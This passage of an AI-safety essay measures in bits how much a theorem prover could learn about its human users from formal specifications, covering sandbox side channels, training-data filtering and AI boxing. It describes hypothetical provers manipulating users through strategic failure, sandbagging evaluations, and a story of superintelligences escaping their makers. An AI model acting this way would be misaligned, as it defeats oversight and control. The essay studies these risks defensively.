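- A puzzle about the sum of the digits of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assumes base ten. Mathematics has no preference for ten, so the authors probably had ten of something to count on.
- Many problems about fluids concern exactly three dimensions, although the equations make sense in others. A long series of them suggests that the authors live in three.
- The prime number 2²⁵⁵ − 19 has no great importance in pure number theory. It is convenient for fast arithmetic on binary computers, and a widely used encryption system depends on it.
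- Competition problems have short statements, neat answers and solutions that a clever person can find in an hour or two. A large collection would give a fair idea of how much its authors can hold in their heads.

The order of the problems is also informative. Suppose a user asks for a theorem, the prover fails, and the next request is the same theorem with one extra assumption. The prover could infer that somebody wanted the result and would accept a weaker version. After many such exchanges, it would have a record of how its users respond to failure, which is what it would need to influence them by choosing when to fail.

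Each of these clues is weak, and most would mean nothing to a system with no idea that problems have authors. They also show how strict Dalrymple's test is. He gives an example of training that passes, in which an AI learns the board game Go by playing against itself. The moves don't come from human games, but people devised the rules and the 19-by-19 board, and the octopuses might well have devised a different game.

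A user could pass the test more convincingly by having a program list formal statements in order of length and giving them all to the prover. Any civilisation could produce much the same list, apart from its notation. But almost all the statements would be worthless, and if someone picked out the useful ones, the selection would again reflect what people want. One participant in the same discussion claimed that a sandbox of this kind would reduce performance little, if at all. Someone replied that this would no longer be true once you wanted to use the AI to improve medicine.

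## Measuring what a specification conveys

Information theory exactly defines the bit, the unit used in the argument over whether a sandbox leaks zero bits. Measuring in bits also lets a user compare six lines about a gate with 125,000 lines about a processor, and add up clues that are each too weak to matter alone.

### Uncertainty in bits

Let W stand for the facts about the world that the prover is not meant to know, and X for the specification it receives. Before reading anything, the prover has some amount of uncertainty about W, which information theorists call entropy:

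$$H(W) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{P(w)}$$

The sum runs over every way w the world might be, and P(w) is the probability of w. Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which possibility is real. Eight equally likely possibilities give 3 bits, because each answer halves the list. If one possibility is almost certain, the entropy is close to zero.

H(W|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the prover has read the specification. The average covers all the specifications it might have received, weighted by how likely each was. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

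$$I(W;X) = H(W) - H(W\,|\,X)$$

If the specification always cuts the eight possibilities down to two, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 2 bits.

The result depends on how W is defined. If W is a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether people read the prover's proofs or only the checker's verdict, H(W) is at most 1 bit, so even the longest specification can't convey more than 1 bit about it. If W is the complete state of the world, it includes the file itself and every choice its author made, so every bit in the file counts as information about W. A user therefore has to decide which facts should stay hidden before calculating anything.

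### Why length sets a ceiling

The total uncertainty about W and X together is the same whichever of them one learns first:

$$H(W) + H(X\,|\,W) = H(X) + H(W\,|\,X)$$

Rearranging this gives a second formula for mutual information, I(W;X) = H(X) − H(X|W). The last term is the uncertainty about the file that would remain for someone who already knew W, and it can't be negative. So

$$I(W;X) \le H(X).$$

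The information a file conveys about the world can't exceed the file's entropy, which is the average amount of information gained by learning the file's contents. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) uses the same inequality.

Compression gives a practical estimate of this ceiling. A compression program assigns short codes to files it treats as likely and long codes to the rest. If the codes can be strung together and still decoded, their average length is at least the entropy H(X), so it is also an upper limit on I(W;X). This limit is rough because it holds only on average. The user must choose the program before seeing the file, because a program written afterwards could contain a copy of the file.

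The level-crossing specification has five constants: 40, 1,400, 12, 1 and 20. Suppose a reader would have found about a thousand values equally plausible for each. Choosing among 1,024 values takes 10 bits, so the constants convey at most 50 bits. The true figure is lower because people tend to choose round numbers and the constants are related (faster trains need a more distant sensor). The form of the formulas adds a little more information.

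Fifty bits are enough in principle to pick out one possibility from about a thousand trillion, and a large specification can convey far more. If each line of the 125,000-line Arm model compressed to 50 bits, which is only a guess, the model could convey at most 6.25 million bits. Most of those bits would concern things nobody needs to hide, such as the order in which Arm's engineers listed the instructions, but the limit is still too high to be reassuring.

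### What one formula is worth

Because mutual information is an average, it can hide what happens when a particular formula turns up. Suppose that a specification would contain a certain formula, perhaps one that forbids anyone but the recipient to learn a message, with probability 0.9 in worlds with rival agents and 0.1 in worlds without them. By Bayes' rule, seeing the formula multiplies the odds in favour of rivals by 0.9/0.1 = 9. This factor is the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm expresses it in bits:

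$$\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$$

A reader who began with odds of 1 to 100 now has odds of 9 to 100, or a probability of about 8 per cent. The reader still thinks rivals are unlikely, but more formulas of the same kind quickly raise that probability.

| Formulas seen | Evidence for rivals | Odds | Probability of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 3.2 bits | 9 to 100 | 8% |
| 2 | 6.3 bits | 81 to 100 | 45% |
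| 3 | 9.5 bits | 729 to 100 | 88% |
| 4 | 12.7 bits | 6,561 to 100 | 98% |

The table assumes that the formulas are independent given the kind of world. Four formulas from the same messaging app would not be independent, because an author who writes one will probably write the others. If they always appeared together, the last three would add no information to the first.

For a single formula and the same starting odds, the mutual information is only about 0.025 bits, because the reader was nearly sure that there were no rivals and expected not to see the formula. If the formula does appear, the reader becomes less certain. The entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 0.41 because the probability of rivals rises from 1 per cent to 8 per cent, which is closer to an even chance. A user who calculated only the average might conclude that the formula was harmless, although it moves the reader a long way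 towards the truth when there are rivals to hide. Mutual information is the right measure for a general policy on what to send, but the likelihood ratio is more useful for a file that is about to go out.

### Adding up many tasks

A useful prover will receive many specifications. If X₁ is the first, X₂ the second and so on, the chain rule gives the total:

$$I(W; X_1,\dots,X_n) = I(W;X_1) + I(W;X_2\,|\,X_1) + \dots + I(W;X_n\,|\,X_1,\dots,X_{n-1})$$

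Each term is the information a specification adds for a reader who remembers all the earlier ones. No term can be negative, so the total never falls. A thousand tasks with 50 bits of constants each could convey up to 50,000 bits.

The sum grows more slowly when tasks repeat. If a second railway specification uses the same speed limit as the first, that constant adds no information the second time. But specifications can also convey more together than separately. Suppose a user multiplies every length by a secret factor to disguise the real distances. The disguised 1,400 metres then means very little by itself. If a later specification applies the same factor to the width of the track, the reader learns the true ratio between the two lengths, which checking each specification on its own would miss.

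The total applies only to a prover that retains information from earlier tasks. If developers restore the prover to its original state after every task, as in the resets that Sarma and Hay list for oracles, each new copy starts with none of the information that earlier specifications conveyed. If they instead train the next version on all the old tasks, that version gets the total at once.

### A test that allows zero bits

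The strictest policy would be to keep the sum at zero. The octopus test from the previous section, which Dalrymple (2022) proposed in *Side-channels*, comes close to this. In the notation of this section, every possible input x must satisfy

$$\frac{P(x\,|\,\text{our universe})}{P(x\,|\,\text{their universe})} = 1.$$

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so an input that passes does not change the reader's odds between the two worlds. If this were true for every pair of worlds the reader considered possible, H(W|X) would equal H(W) and the mutual information would be zero.

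Dalrymple's version is weaker than that because it compares only universes in which somebody built an AI, so an input could pass and still show that builders exist. He claims only that the test, with a suitable sandbox, would stop a system from learning particular facts about subjects like human psychology, virology or biochemistry. Keeping a system ignorant of such facts is most of what is needed to prevent manipulation through ignorance. The test helps less against plans to acquire computers, since the octopuses have computers too.

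Dalrymple suggests that one reason people find it hard to imagine even an arbitrarily strong Go program killing anyone is that self-play passes the test. He also describes a riskier compromise that would be more useful to engineers, in which developers train a system in a simulator of Newtonian physics filled with fairly rigid, randomly shaped objects. Atoms in the octopuses' universe obey different laws from ours, but brick-sized objects might well move in much the same way in both universes, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

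Domain assumptions can't pass the test, because K has to rule out some of the ways the world could have been. For example, one assumption might be that a pilot needs 5 seconds to respond to an advisory. If human engineers would write that figure in 50% of their aircraft specifications and octopus engineers in 1% of theirs (both numbers are invented), the likelihood ratio is 50, or about 5.6 bits of evidence. A user could pass the test by choosing the delay at random, but then the theorem would probably not apply to any real cockpit.

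### Does a careful sandbox leak nothing?

The chain rule makes clear how much the zero-leak claim in *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* covers. Let Z be everything that reaches the system by some other route than the specification, such as the timing of its own operations or faults in its hardware. Then

$$I(W;X,Z) = I(W;X) + I(W;Z\,|\,X).$$

The claim is that the second term is zero. It says nothing about the first.

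There is a fairly good argument that a system inside a deterministic program can learn only from the program's input. If the program always computes the same output from the same input, nothing else about its surroundings can affect the result. Dalrymple thinks the system could discover at most that whoever runs it has a certain amount of computing power, and he is not sure it could discover even that. He acknowledges that this kind of determinism is unusual in practice, but points out that the programs behind blockchain contracts already have it.

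Several commenters replied that real hardware is never a perfect mathematical function, because cosmic rays and faulty chips can change the contents of memory. Dalrymple responded by citing a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory errors per billion device-hours in large computing clusters, and estimated that training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. Even at the top of both ranges, that is an average of 0.06 errors per training run. The errors would also be close to random, so they would carry hardly any information about people. The later post concludes from this that the remaining errors are useless for escape, even in theory. Dalrymple was more careful, and agreed that no engineering is absolutely free of faults.

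Another commenter raised a problem that determinism does not solve. Computers store most non-whole numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the answer. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. If a machine adds up a long list by splitting it equally among eight processor cores, the rounding errors depend on that split and could reveal how the machine divided the work, even though every run gives the same total.

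The commenter guessed that each choice behind the number format, such as its total length, the space for the exponent and a separate "minus zero", conveys one bit or a few. Dalrymple replied that binary formats of this kind are probably natural for any civilisation. He expected at least 10 per cent of alien computers to share one of the odder features, a special way of storing numbers very close to zero. On that estimate, the feature conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The commenter answered that such bits add up, though nobody knows how many an AI would need.

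So a careful developer could probably make the second term very small. But for a prover with real engineering tasks, the first term is the large one, and the sandbox has no effect on it because the user supplies that information deliberately.

### One world to measure

Estimating I(W;X) directly would require looking at many different worlds, recording the specification each one produced, and measuring how closely the two were related. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano (2021) discusses a plan to keep an AI from knowing much about people, so that answering questions honestly is easier for it than predicting what people would say. In a comment on the post, he points out that mutual information is a problematic measure for this plan because nobody can run the whole training process many times in worlds where humans are different.

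More samples would not help as much as one might expect. McAllester and Stratos prove that if a method works whatever the underlying probabilities are, the lower limit on mutual information that it can guarantee from N samples is almost never above

$$2 \ln N + 5.$$

The limit is in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. With a million samples it is 47 bits, which is less than the ceiling for the constants of one level crossing. Upper limits on entropy are much easier to estimate, for example by compression. A user can therefore sometimes show that a specification conveys at most a certain amount, but can't generally show that it conveys at least a large amount. The upper limit is the one that matters for safety, but it is informative only when the specification is short.

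Christiano also considers a more practical method, in which a second AI acts as an adversary and tries to extract facts about people from the first AI's internal states. If it fails, perhaps the first AI doesn't have those facts. The adversary has to be trained to answer questions about people, but if it learns the facts in training, its success would prove nothing about the first AI. Developers could limit its training to prevent this. A weak adversary, however, might miss facts that the first AI had learned and stored in an obscure form.

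The problem is less severe for facts that vary within our own world. A team could collect specifications from the railways of thirty countries, disguise the names and test how often a second system identifies the country. That experiment would use real samples, and its results would show how distinctive the constants are. But a model of humans consists of facts about traits that all people share, such as how they weigh evidence or respond to flattery, and no similar experiment is possible for those.

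### What a limited reader can extract

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because infinite computation would decode them, but they are practically worthless to anyone without the key.

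Their alternative starts from a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Each method f takes a specification and returns a probability for every possible answer. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any method in V can achieve:

$$H_V(W\,|\,X) = \min_{f \in V}\; \text{average of } \log_2 \frac{1}{f[X](W)}$$

where f[X](W) is the probability that f gives to the true answer after reading X. H_V(W) is the same quantity for a reader who has to predict without the specification. Usable information is the difference:

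$$I_V(X \to W) = H_V(W) - H_V(W\,|\,X)$$

If V contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, but the reader predicts as well as possible without the specification, usable information is at most the mutual information and can be far less.

No computation on X can increase the mutual information between X and W, but Xu and colleagues show that computation can increase usable information. Decoding a message does so, even though the decoded text contains nothing that wasn't already in the coded one, and so does turning a program's machine code back into readable source code. If a user tests a prover on specifications that contain machine code and finds that it can work out almost nothing about the program's purpose, that result therefore applies only to that prover and the time it had. A stronger prover, or the same one with more time,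 might extract much more from the same files, including old ones that the user considered safe.

Unlike ordinary mutual information, usable information can be estimated reliably from samples if V is simple enough. The estimate still requires samples of W, so it does not get around Christiano's objection. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which compares the probability a reader gives to the truth before and after seeing a particular input. In the example of the rival agents, if there really are rivals, the formula raises the probability of the truth from 1 per cent to 8, a gain of 3.1 bits. If there are none and the formula appears anyway, the probability of the truth falls from 99 per cent to 92, a loss of 0.1 bits. A negative value means the reader would have done better to ignore the input.

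A reader with limited computing power can also learn more from an input than its length suggests. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, which learned to play games at a superhuman level from the rules alone, without human data. Because the rules and the learning method are both short, classical information theory implies that AlphaZero learned little or nothing. They think this "is clearly missing the mark" and propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a reader with limited computing power can extract from data.

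Unlike compressed length, their measure separates structure from noise. A settings file full of random passwords compresses badly, so its ceiling is high, but there is almost nothing to learn from it. A short specification with a lot to learn from it is more worrying for a prover. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, fit in a few lines, yet running them produces moving shapes that interact in regular ways. A reader that can't calculate every step exactly can learn those regularities and use them to predict what comes next. Similarly, a few lines of true physics in K could lead to many conclusions about how solid objects behave. The formulas already imply these conclusions, so the ceiling on mutual information still holds, but a system that had worked them out would be much better prepared to act on them.

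The order of the tasks also matters for a limited reader. The chain rule gives the same total in any order, but Finzi and colleagues note that language models learn English better from text in normal order than from reversed text. A prover that received simple specifications before complicated ones could learn more than one that received the same files shuffled.

### Bits and danger

Even a perfect count of the bits conveyed would not show how dangerous they were. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, repeat an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith in which two systems each leak part of a random 80-bit secret. The first reveals the entire secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise reveals only that it is not. The second always reveals the first 11 bits. Measured by mutual information, the second leaks slightly more, 11 bits against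 about 10.2. But an attacker who watches the first system can guess the whole secret with a probability of at least 1/8, while one who watches the second has a chance of about 1 in 590 billion billion.

Issa and colleagues prefer a measure they call maximal leakage. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation could improve an attacker's chance of correctly guessing any fact about the secret. A leakage of ℓ bits means that no such chance rises by more than a factor of 2^ℓ. This suits a user who doesn't know what a prover might want to find out. Maximal leakage is never lower than mutual information. For the formula about rival agents, maximal leakage is 0.85 bits and mutual information is 0.025 bits. Maximal leakage also doesn't depend on the reader's starting odds, which a user could only guess.

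A specification's length still limits this stricter measure. If a specification can take at most 2⁵⁰ different forms, it can't improve anyone's chance of guessing anything by more than a factor of 2⁵⁰. This limit would protect a random 128-bit key, which would still have at least 78 bits of uncertainty left, but not a fact with only two possible values.

Elliot McKernon and Justin Shovelain, in *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, nonetheless suggest limiting the number of bits an AI receives as a safety measure. They suppose that a harmful action requires some minimum amount of information about the surroundings, and that an AI with less than that can't carry it out, however intelligent it is. They base this on a result in control theory by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, which shows that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by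 at most one bit more than it could without looking.

John Wentworth had already found a counterexample to a related conjecture, in which a short password unlocks a much larger channel. If the password is 50 random bits, an agent that doesn't know it has almost no chance of guessing it in one try, but an agent that does can send or steer as much as the channel allows. The 50 bits then give the agent far more than 50 bits of control. McKernon and Shovelain reply that the password is useful only because the agent can follow it up, and that a budget would restrict the follow-up too. This is reasonable if the restriction covers the system's whole lifetime, since a prover that keeps its memory and receives new tasks every day has many chances to follow up.

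They also concede that bits are hazardous only if they are relevant to a hazardous action, and that probably only a small share are. Withholding only the relevant bits would be more practical, but it gives up the guarantee, because someone has to judge correctly which bits are relevant. This is hard to judge for a specification. A prover that wanted to influence its users might have no use for the 6 million bits of a processor model, but it would learn whether trying was worthwhile from the single bit that settles whether anyone reads its proofs.

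## What the prover already knows and what it could infer

What a prover can infer from a specification depends partly on the prover's training. A system trained on thousands of security papers could have learned that secrecy formulas are a sign of rivals, while one trained only on arithmetic would have no basis for that inference.

### How ignorant are existing provers?

Minimo, described in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), is probably the purest design. It starts with only the axioms of one area of mathematics, then makes up conjectures, tries to prove them and learns from the attempts. The method comes from research on AI systems that explore without being given a goal. People chose the axioms and the formal language but supplied no problems or proofs.

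AlphaGeometry, from Google DeepMind, is nearly as ignorant. Its training problems are synthetic, which means that a program made up geometrical figures and worked out what follows from them. Such problems lack most of the clues about authors that a collection of competition problems contains. (The choice of plane geometry is a small clue in itself, since people live among surfaces that look flat.)

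AlphaProof, from the same company, has more information to draw on. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learned to find proofs in Lean. Its developers first trained it on code and mathematical text. According to Nature Asia (2025), they then automatically converted 80 million statements into formal ones, and AlphaProof practised on those by trial and error. Working with a second version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching silver-medal standard.

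The early training on code matters most for the ignorance rationale. Ordinary code often refers to files, networks, passwords and companies, and Lean's own source code is public, so AlphaProof's training data may well have included it. A prover with this background might know little about how to flatter people but a lot about computers and the program that checks its proofs.

General models now lead in mathematics, and they also know the most about the world. The table shows how differently each type of system might interpret the same file, such as the Arm processor model with its names removed. The last column gives estimates rather than test results.

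| System | Main training material | What the Arm model would probably look like to it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimo | Axioms, and its own conjectures and proofs | A very long pattern unlike anything it has seen |
| AlphaGeometry | Synthetic geometry problems | The same |
| AlphaProof | Code and mathematical text, then 80 million formal statements | A computer, perhaps of a type it can name |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Text on almost every subject | An Arm processor, with its uses and some of its known flaws |

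None of these four is both ignorant and strong across all of mathematics. AlphaGeometry is strong in one subject, and the Minimo paper presents its system as a first step. The systems with the best results had help from human text, but this doesn't show that a strong and ignorant prover is impossible.

Developers can partly check how ignorant a system is by measuring how badly it predicts a given kind of text. *Nothing from Something* (2026) applies this method to language models trained on text without numbers or arithmetic symbols. To confirm that the filter had worked, the researchers trained a comparison model on the same amount of unfiltered text and measured how well both models predicted arithmetic problems. The filtered model did significantly worse, as expected of a model trained without the symbols.

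A developer could run a similar test on a prover, but with formulas instead of English, because a system that has never seen English will assign a low probability to all of it. For example, the developer could check whether the prover assigns a higher probability to a falling object with an acceleration of 9.81 than to one with 9.18. If it does, its training contained information about Earth.

### Deleting one subject from the training text

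Developers who can't build a strong prover from axioms alone might start with ordinary text and delete whatever the prover shouldn't know. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of filtering for a different purpose, to make language models that anyone could download but that would be of little use for making biological weapons. For safety, they used the fairly harmless background knowledge that such work would require as a stand-in.

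The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program searched every document for about 6,000 suspicious terms and flagged any document containing at least two. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless.

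The standard test has four answers per question, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question, leaving 868. The filtered models did clearly worse on these than the unfiltered one. On a version that hid the list of answers, they scored no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects barely changed.

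The filtered models' ignorance was also fairly durable. After further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific papers, they improved but still performed worse than the unfiltered model at 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues also had another AI rewrite the papers with false biology and mixed the results into the training, expecting false beliefs to be even harder to undo than missing knowledge. This failed, and the filtered models often scored higher on the real test afterwards. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

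### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

A prover receives a specification with the task, not during training, so the most relevant experiment is one in which O'Brien and colleagues gave the missing information back with the question. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model, write questions about the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Experts were supposed to know the answers without seeing the abstract, while non-experts were supposed to find the questions hard without it and trivial with it.

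The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts. Adding the abstracts brought them close to the unfiltered model, though EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, notes that a small gap remained. Filtering had almost no effect on the models' ability to use facts they were given.

K does for a prover what the abstract does here. If a user supplies a pilot's response time, the proof works just as well even if the prover's training never mentioned pilots.

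O'Brien and colleagues found a partial remedy in circuit breaking, an extra round of training that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever a forbidden subject comes up. It stopped the models from using the abstracts, although no model resisted a combination of further training and abstracts. But circuit breaking can't work for subjects that appear in a prover's own assumptions. A proof about a DNA synthesiser has to use the formulas about DNA, so a prover whose reasoning breaks down whenever DNA comes up can't complete it.

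The experiment is still quite far from the situation of a mathematics-only prover. The filtered models could read English, and they knew ordinary biology and almost everything else in their training text. They lacked a narrow set of facts surrounded by familiar ones, and the questions tested whether they could find an answer in a passage, not whether they could infer something it didn't state. A prover that receives formulas under meaningless names has no such familiar facts to draw on.

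Filtering may also be unable to produce a mathematics-only prover in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues compared their own success at filtering with other people's failure to filter out toxic language. They suggest that filtering works well for precise facts that few documents contain, and badly for general tendencies. How people think and what they want seem to belong with the general tendencies, since nearly every text that people write contains some evidence of them. A filter strict enough to remove all of that evidence would leave so little text that a developer might as well start from axioms.

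### How quickly withheld knowledge comes back

Some developers will be tempted to train the next version of a prover on its old tasks, because proofs of real specifications are valuable training material. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld particular skills from models during training and then measured how much data the models needed to acquire them. Their results give an idea of how fast training on old tasks could undo a prover's ignorance.

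Their clearest case is chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in recorded games, and for some of the models they removed every game containing a check. They then tested the models on positions with a check. Models trained without checks ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on all games.

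The models had not inferred the rule that a player in check must get out of check. In a related experiment, a model saw checks in its training games but was not trained on how to answer them. It gave about half its probability to illegal moves that left the king in check. It had learned which escapes were good from the rest of chess, but had not learned that escaping was required.

The models then needed very little data to learn the rule, between 0.10 and 0.78 per cent of what a new model would need to reach the same level (or 3.1 to 7.5 per cent, counting some preparatory steps on other data). Marosi and Antal also tried an artificial rule that was equally hard to learn from scratch but had nothing to do with chess, because it shuffled the labels of the correct moves. The trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn that one. So they needed less data for the real rule largely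 because of what they knew about chess, rather than a general ability to learn quickly.

The saving also grows as models improve. Marosi and Antal cite a study by Rathi and Radford, who filtered a medical subject out of models of various sizes. The filter left a wider gap in larger models, but those models also needed a smaller share of their original data to close it. Marosi and Antal found both trends in their own models. A developer who tests only the finished model would see only the wider gap.

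It is unclear how far this applies to a prover that lacks the whole physical and social world instead of a single rule of chess. The result depends on how much the remaining training supports the missing skill. Mathematics probably supports mechanics very well, because someone who knows calculus already has most of what they need to understand how a train brakes, but it would support psychology much less. If so, a prover retrained on old specifications would catch up on physics and computers long before it learned to manipulate people. This is somewhat reassuring about manipulation, but not about plans to obtain more computers.

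### Working out what no file states

A model can learn a fact that no single document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained language models on data in which only hints of a fact appeared, scattered across many examples. In one task, the examples gave distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. Afterwards, the model could state that the city was Paris and use this to answer further questions, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on pairs of numbers x and f(x) could define f and compute its inverse.

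The Paris result depends heavily on the use of general models, which had already learned where the other cities were and which city lies at the right distance from all of them. A prover without that knowledge could never infer the name.

The prover could infer other things, though. Suppose an airline's specification lists the distances between four places, P, A, B and M, under meaningless names. P, A and B are each 10,000 km apart. M is 5,000 km from both A and B, so it lies halfway between them. On a flat surface, M would be about 8,660 km from P, but the listed distance is 10,000 km, so the prover could work out that the surface isn't flat.

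No flat map fits these six numbers. If the places lie on a sphere of radius R, they have to satisfy

$$\cos\frac{PA}{R} = \cos\frac{AM}{R}\,\cos\frac{PM}{R},$$

which is the spherical version of Pythagoras' theorem. With PA = PM = 10,000 and AM = 5,000, the equation holds only if 10,000 km is exactly a quarter of the way round. The sphere is therefore 40,000 km in circumference. (The distances are right for Earth if P is the North Pole and the other three places are on the equator.)

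A prover that treated the numbers as a record of something real could do this calculation with no knowledge of geography. The result would give the shape of the surface its users travel on, and its size in their units. This is structure in Newman's sense, and it would not show that the surface belongs to a planet.

A system's background also affects how developers can test it for ignorance. A general model that has read about AI evaluations could suspect that a small, odd specification is part of one, and if it had a reason to seem ignorant, it could deliberately answer badly. A prover that has seen only mathematics has no concept of an evaluation, so poor results from it are better evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

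### Three frames of a falling apple

All these experiments involve systems with modest abilities, whereas the ignorance rationale is meant for provers far more capable than people. People have long disagreed about how much such a reasoner could work out from very little data.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, uses a short story to argue that a great deal can be inferred from little data. In a world where people as intelligent as Einstein are common, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. The sequence nearly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests the rows of a picture. The flickering stops after a month and a half, and physicists and code-breakers spend the next ten years studying the 4,194,304 bits. They develop two theories: the picture is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, or the grid is a simple automaton. Then a second picture arrives, and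 its first 128 bits fit the first theory and rule out the second.

Many pictures later, creatures with tentacles appear and try to teach the word for "rock". The readers conclude that the senders are not very bright, work out their likely psychology and talk them into providing internet access. They then take over the senders' world in about three days of the senders' time.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, at least as one hypothesis. He accepts that information theory limits how much can be inferred from evidence, since no single bit can be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But he thinks people wrongly assume that because there is a limit, it must be low.

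His argument applies to mathematics-only provers because he explains where the hypotheses would come from. He argues that mathematicians would have invented calculus without ever seeing a ball accelerate, and vector spaces and projections without ever looking at a photograph. On this view, a prover with complete knowledge of mathematics would already have the equations of many possible worlds and would need only enough evidence to choose between them. The rough ceiling of 6.25 million bits for the Arm model is higher than the number of bits in a single picture from the story.

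The readers in the story, however, already know physics and evolutionary theory, and they understand what it means to send a message. They also learn almost nothing about the senders' minds until the senders appear in the pictures. One commenter in an early discussion of such claims argued that a reasoner would know little about how to manipulate its makers even if it had somehow worked out that they breathe oxygen, see three primary colours and live on a planet of a certain size. Creatures like that could still have very different psychologies.

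### A physicist's reply

The most thorough rebuttal of the sentence about the apple is a 2023 piece by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. He agrees that a superintelligence would have no trouble with the mathematics, that the first frames would be very informative, and that two frames might be enough to work out that objects exist in three dimensions. His objections concern what comes after that.

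Much of the later data would be redundant. Once the first 20 frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the 21st adds hardly anything.

The important effects would also be far too small to see. Under Newton's law of gravitation, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than 3 trillionths of a newton. titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times as much. (His figure for the apples' gravitational acceleration is more than ten times too small, but a webcam couldn't detect the correct one either.) Averaging over many videos wouldn't solve this, because two apples side by side also change how the air flows around them, which could push them together or apart. To measure the gravitational force between two objects, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the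 wind.

In the video, both apples fall in the same direction at the same rate and don't approach each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's law of gravity. Other explanations also fit: the ground might pull on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's law, the reasoner has to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. General relativity is even harder to infer, since its prediction for Mercury's orbit differs from Newton's by only about a hundredth of a degree per century.

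titotal reveals that the apple and the grass in his illustrations are computer graphics. The programs that drew them contained no law of gravity, so no reasoner could have inferred one from the illustrations.

He is right about the webcam if "invent as a hypothesis" means having good grounds for taking the hypothesis seriously. He acknowledges that his objections don't apply if it means only that the equations would be somewhere on the reasoner's list, but a theory that is merely on the list is no use for planning.

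### Why a specification is easier to learn from than a webcam

Most of titotal's obstacles protect people from a reasoner that has to learn from raw observations. K instead contains the results of experiments that engineers have already done, with the noise removed, the variables separated and the law written down. If a user wants a proof about a satellite, K will contain Newton's formula for gravity, including the square of the distance and the measured constant. The user has told the prover about the force, so the prover doesn't have to detect 3 trillionths of a newton in a breeze.

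The objection about rival explanations does apply here. In a specification for a lift, a loose object might accelerate downwards at 9.81 metres per second squared. That is the rate on Earth, but it would also be the rate on a planet with four times the mass and twice the radius, or in a spaceship accelerating at the same rate. The point about computer graphics also applies, because a prover can't tell from the formulas whether they describe a real lift, one in a video game or one made up for an exercise.

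People who discussed titotal's post disagreed about how much evidence it would take to overcome this. One thought the laws of physics would fit in a computer program of less than a kilobyte, so a picture of a few megabytes was more than enough to identify them. Another objected that the reasoner must also infer a camera, a planet and apples, all of which take much longer to describe than the laws.

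The same reasoning works for a specification. Yudkowsky takes as his ideal Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and halves its starting weight for each extra bit in its description. Let A be a detailed account of a physical world with railways in it. Let B be the dull hypothesis that the five constants in the level-crossing specification are arbitrary numbers between 1 and 1,024. If A takes L bits more to describe than B, then after reading the constants x,

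$$\frac{P(A\,|\,x)}{P(B\,|\,x)} = 2^{-L}\cdot\frac{P(x\,|\,A)}{P(x\,|\,B)} \;\le\; 2^{50-L}.$$

The inequality holds because these five numbers have probability 2⁻⁵⁰ under B and at most 1 under A. So if A takes over 50 more bits to describe than B, the ideal reasoner still prefers B. The laws of physics would take about 8,000 bits even on the optimistic estimate of a kilobyte, so the numbers from a single level crossing couldn't convince such a reasoner of anything that elaborate. A vaguer hypothesis, such as that the numbers describe something with a top speed, takes far fewer bits, so the reasoner might be able to infer it.

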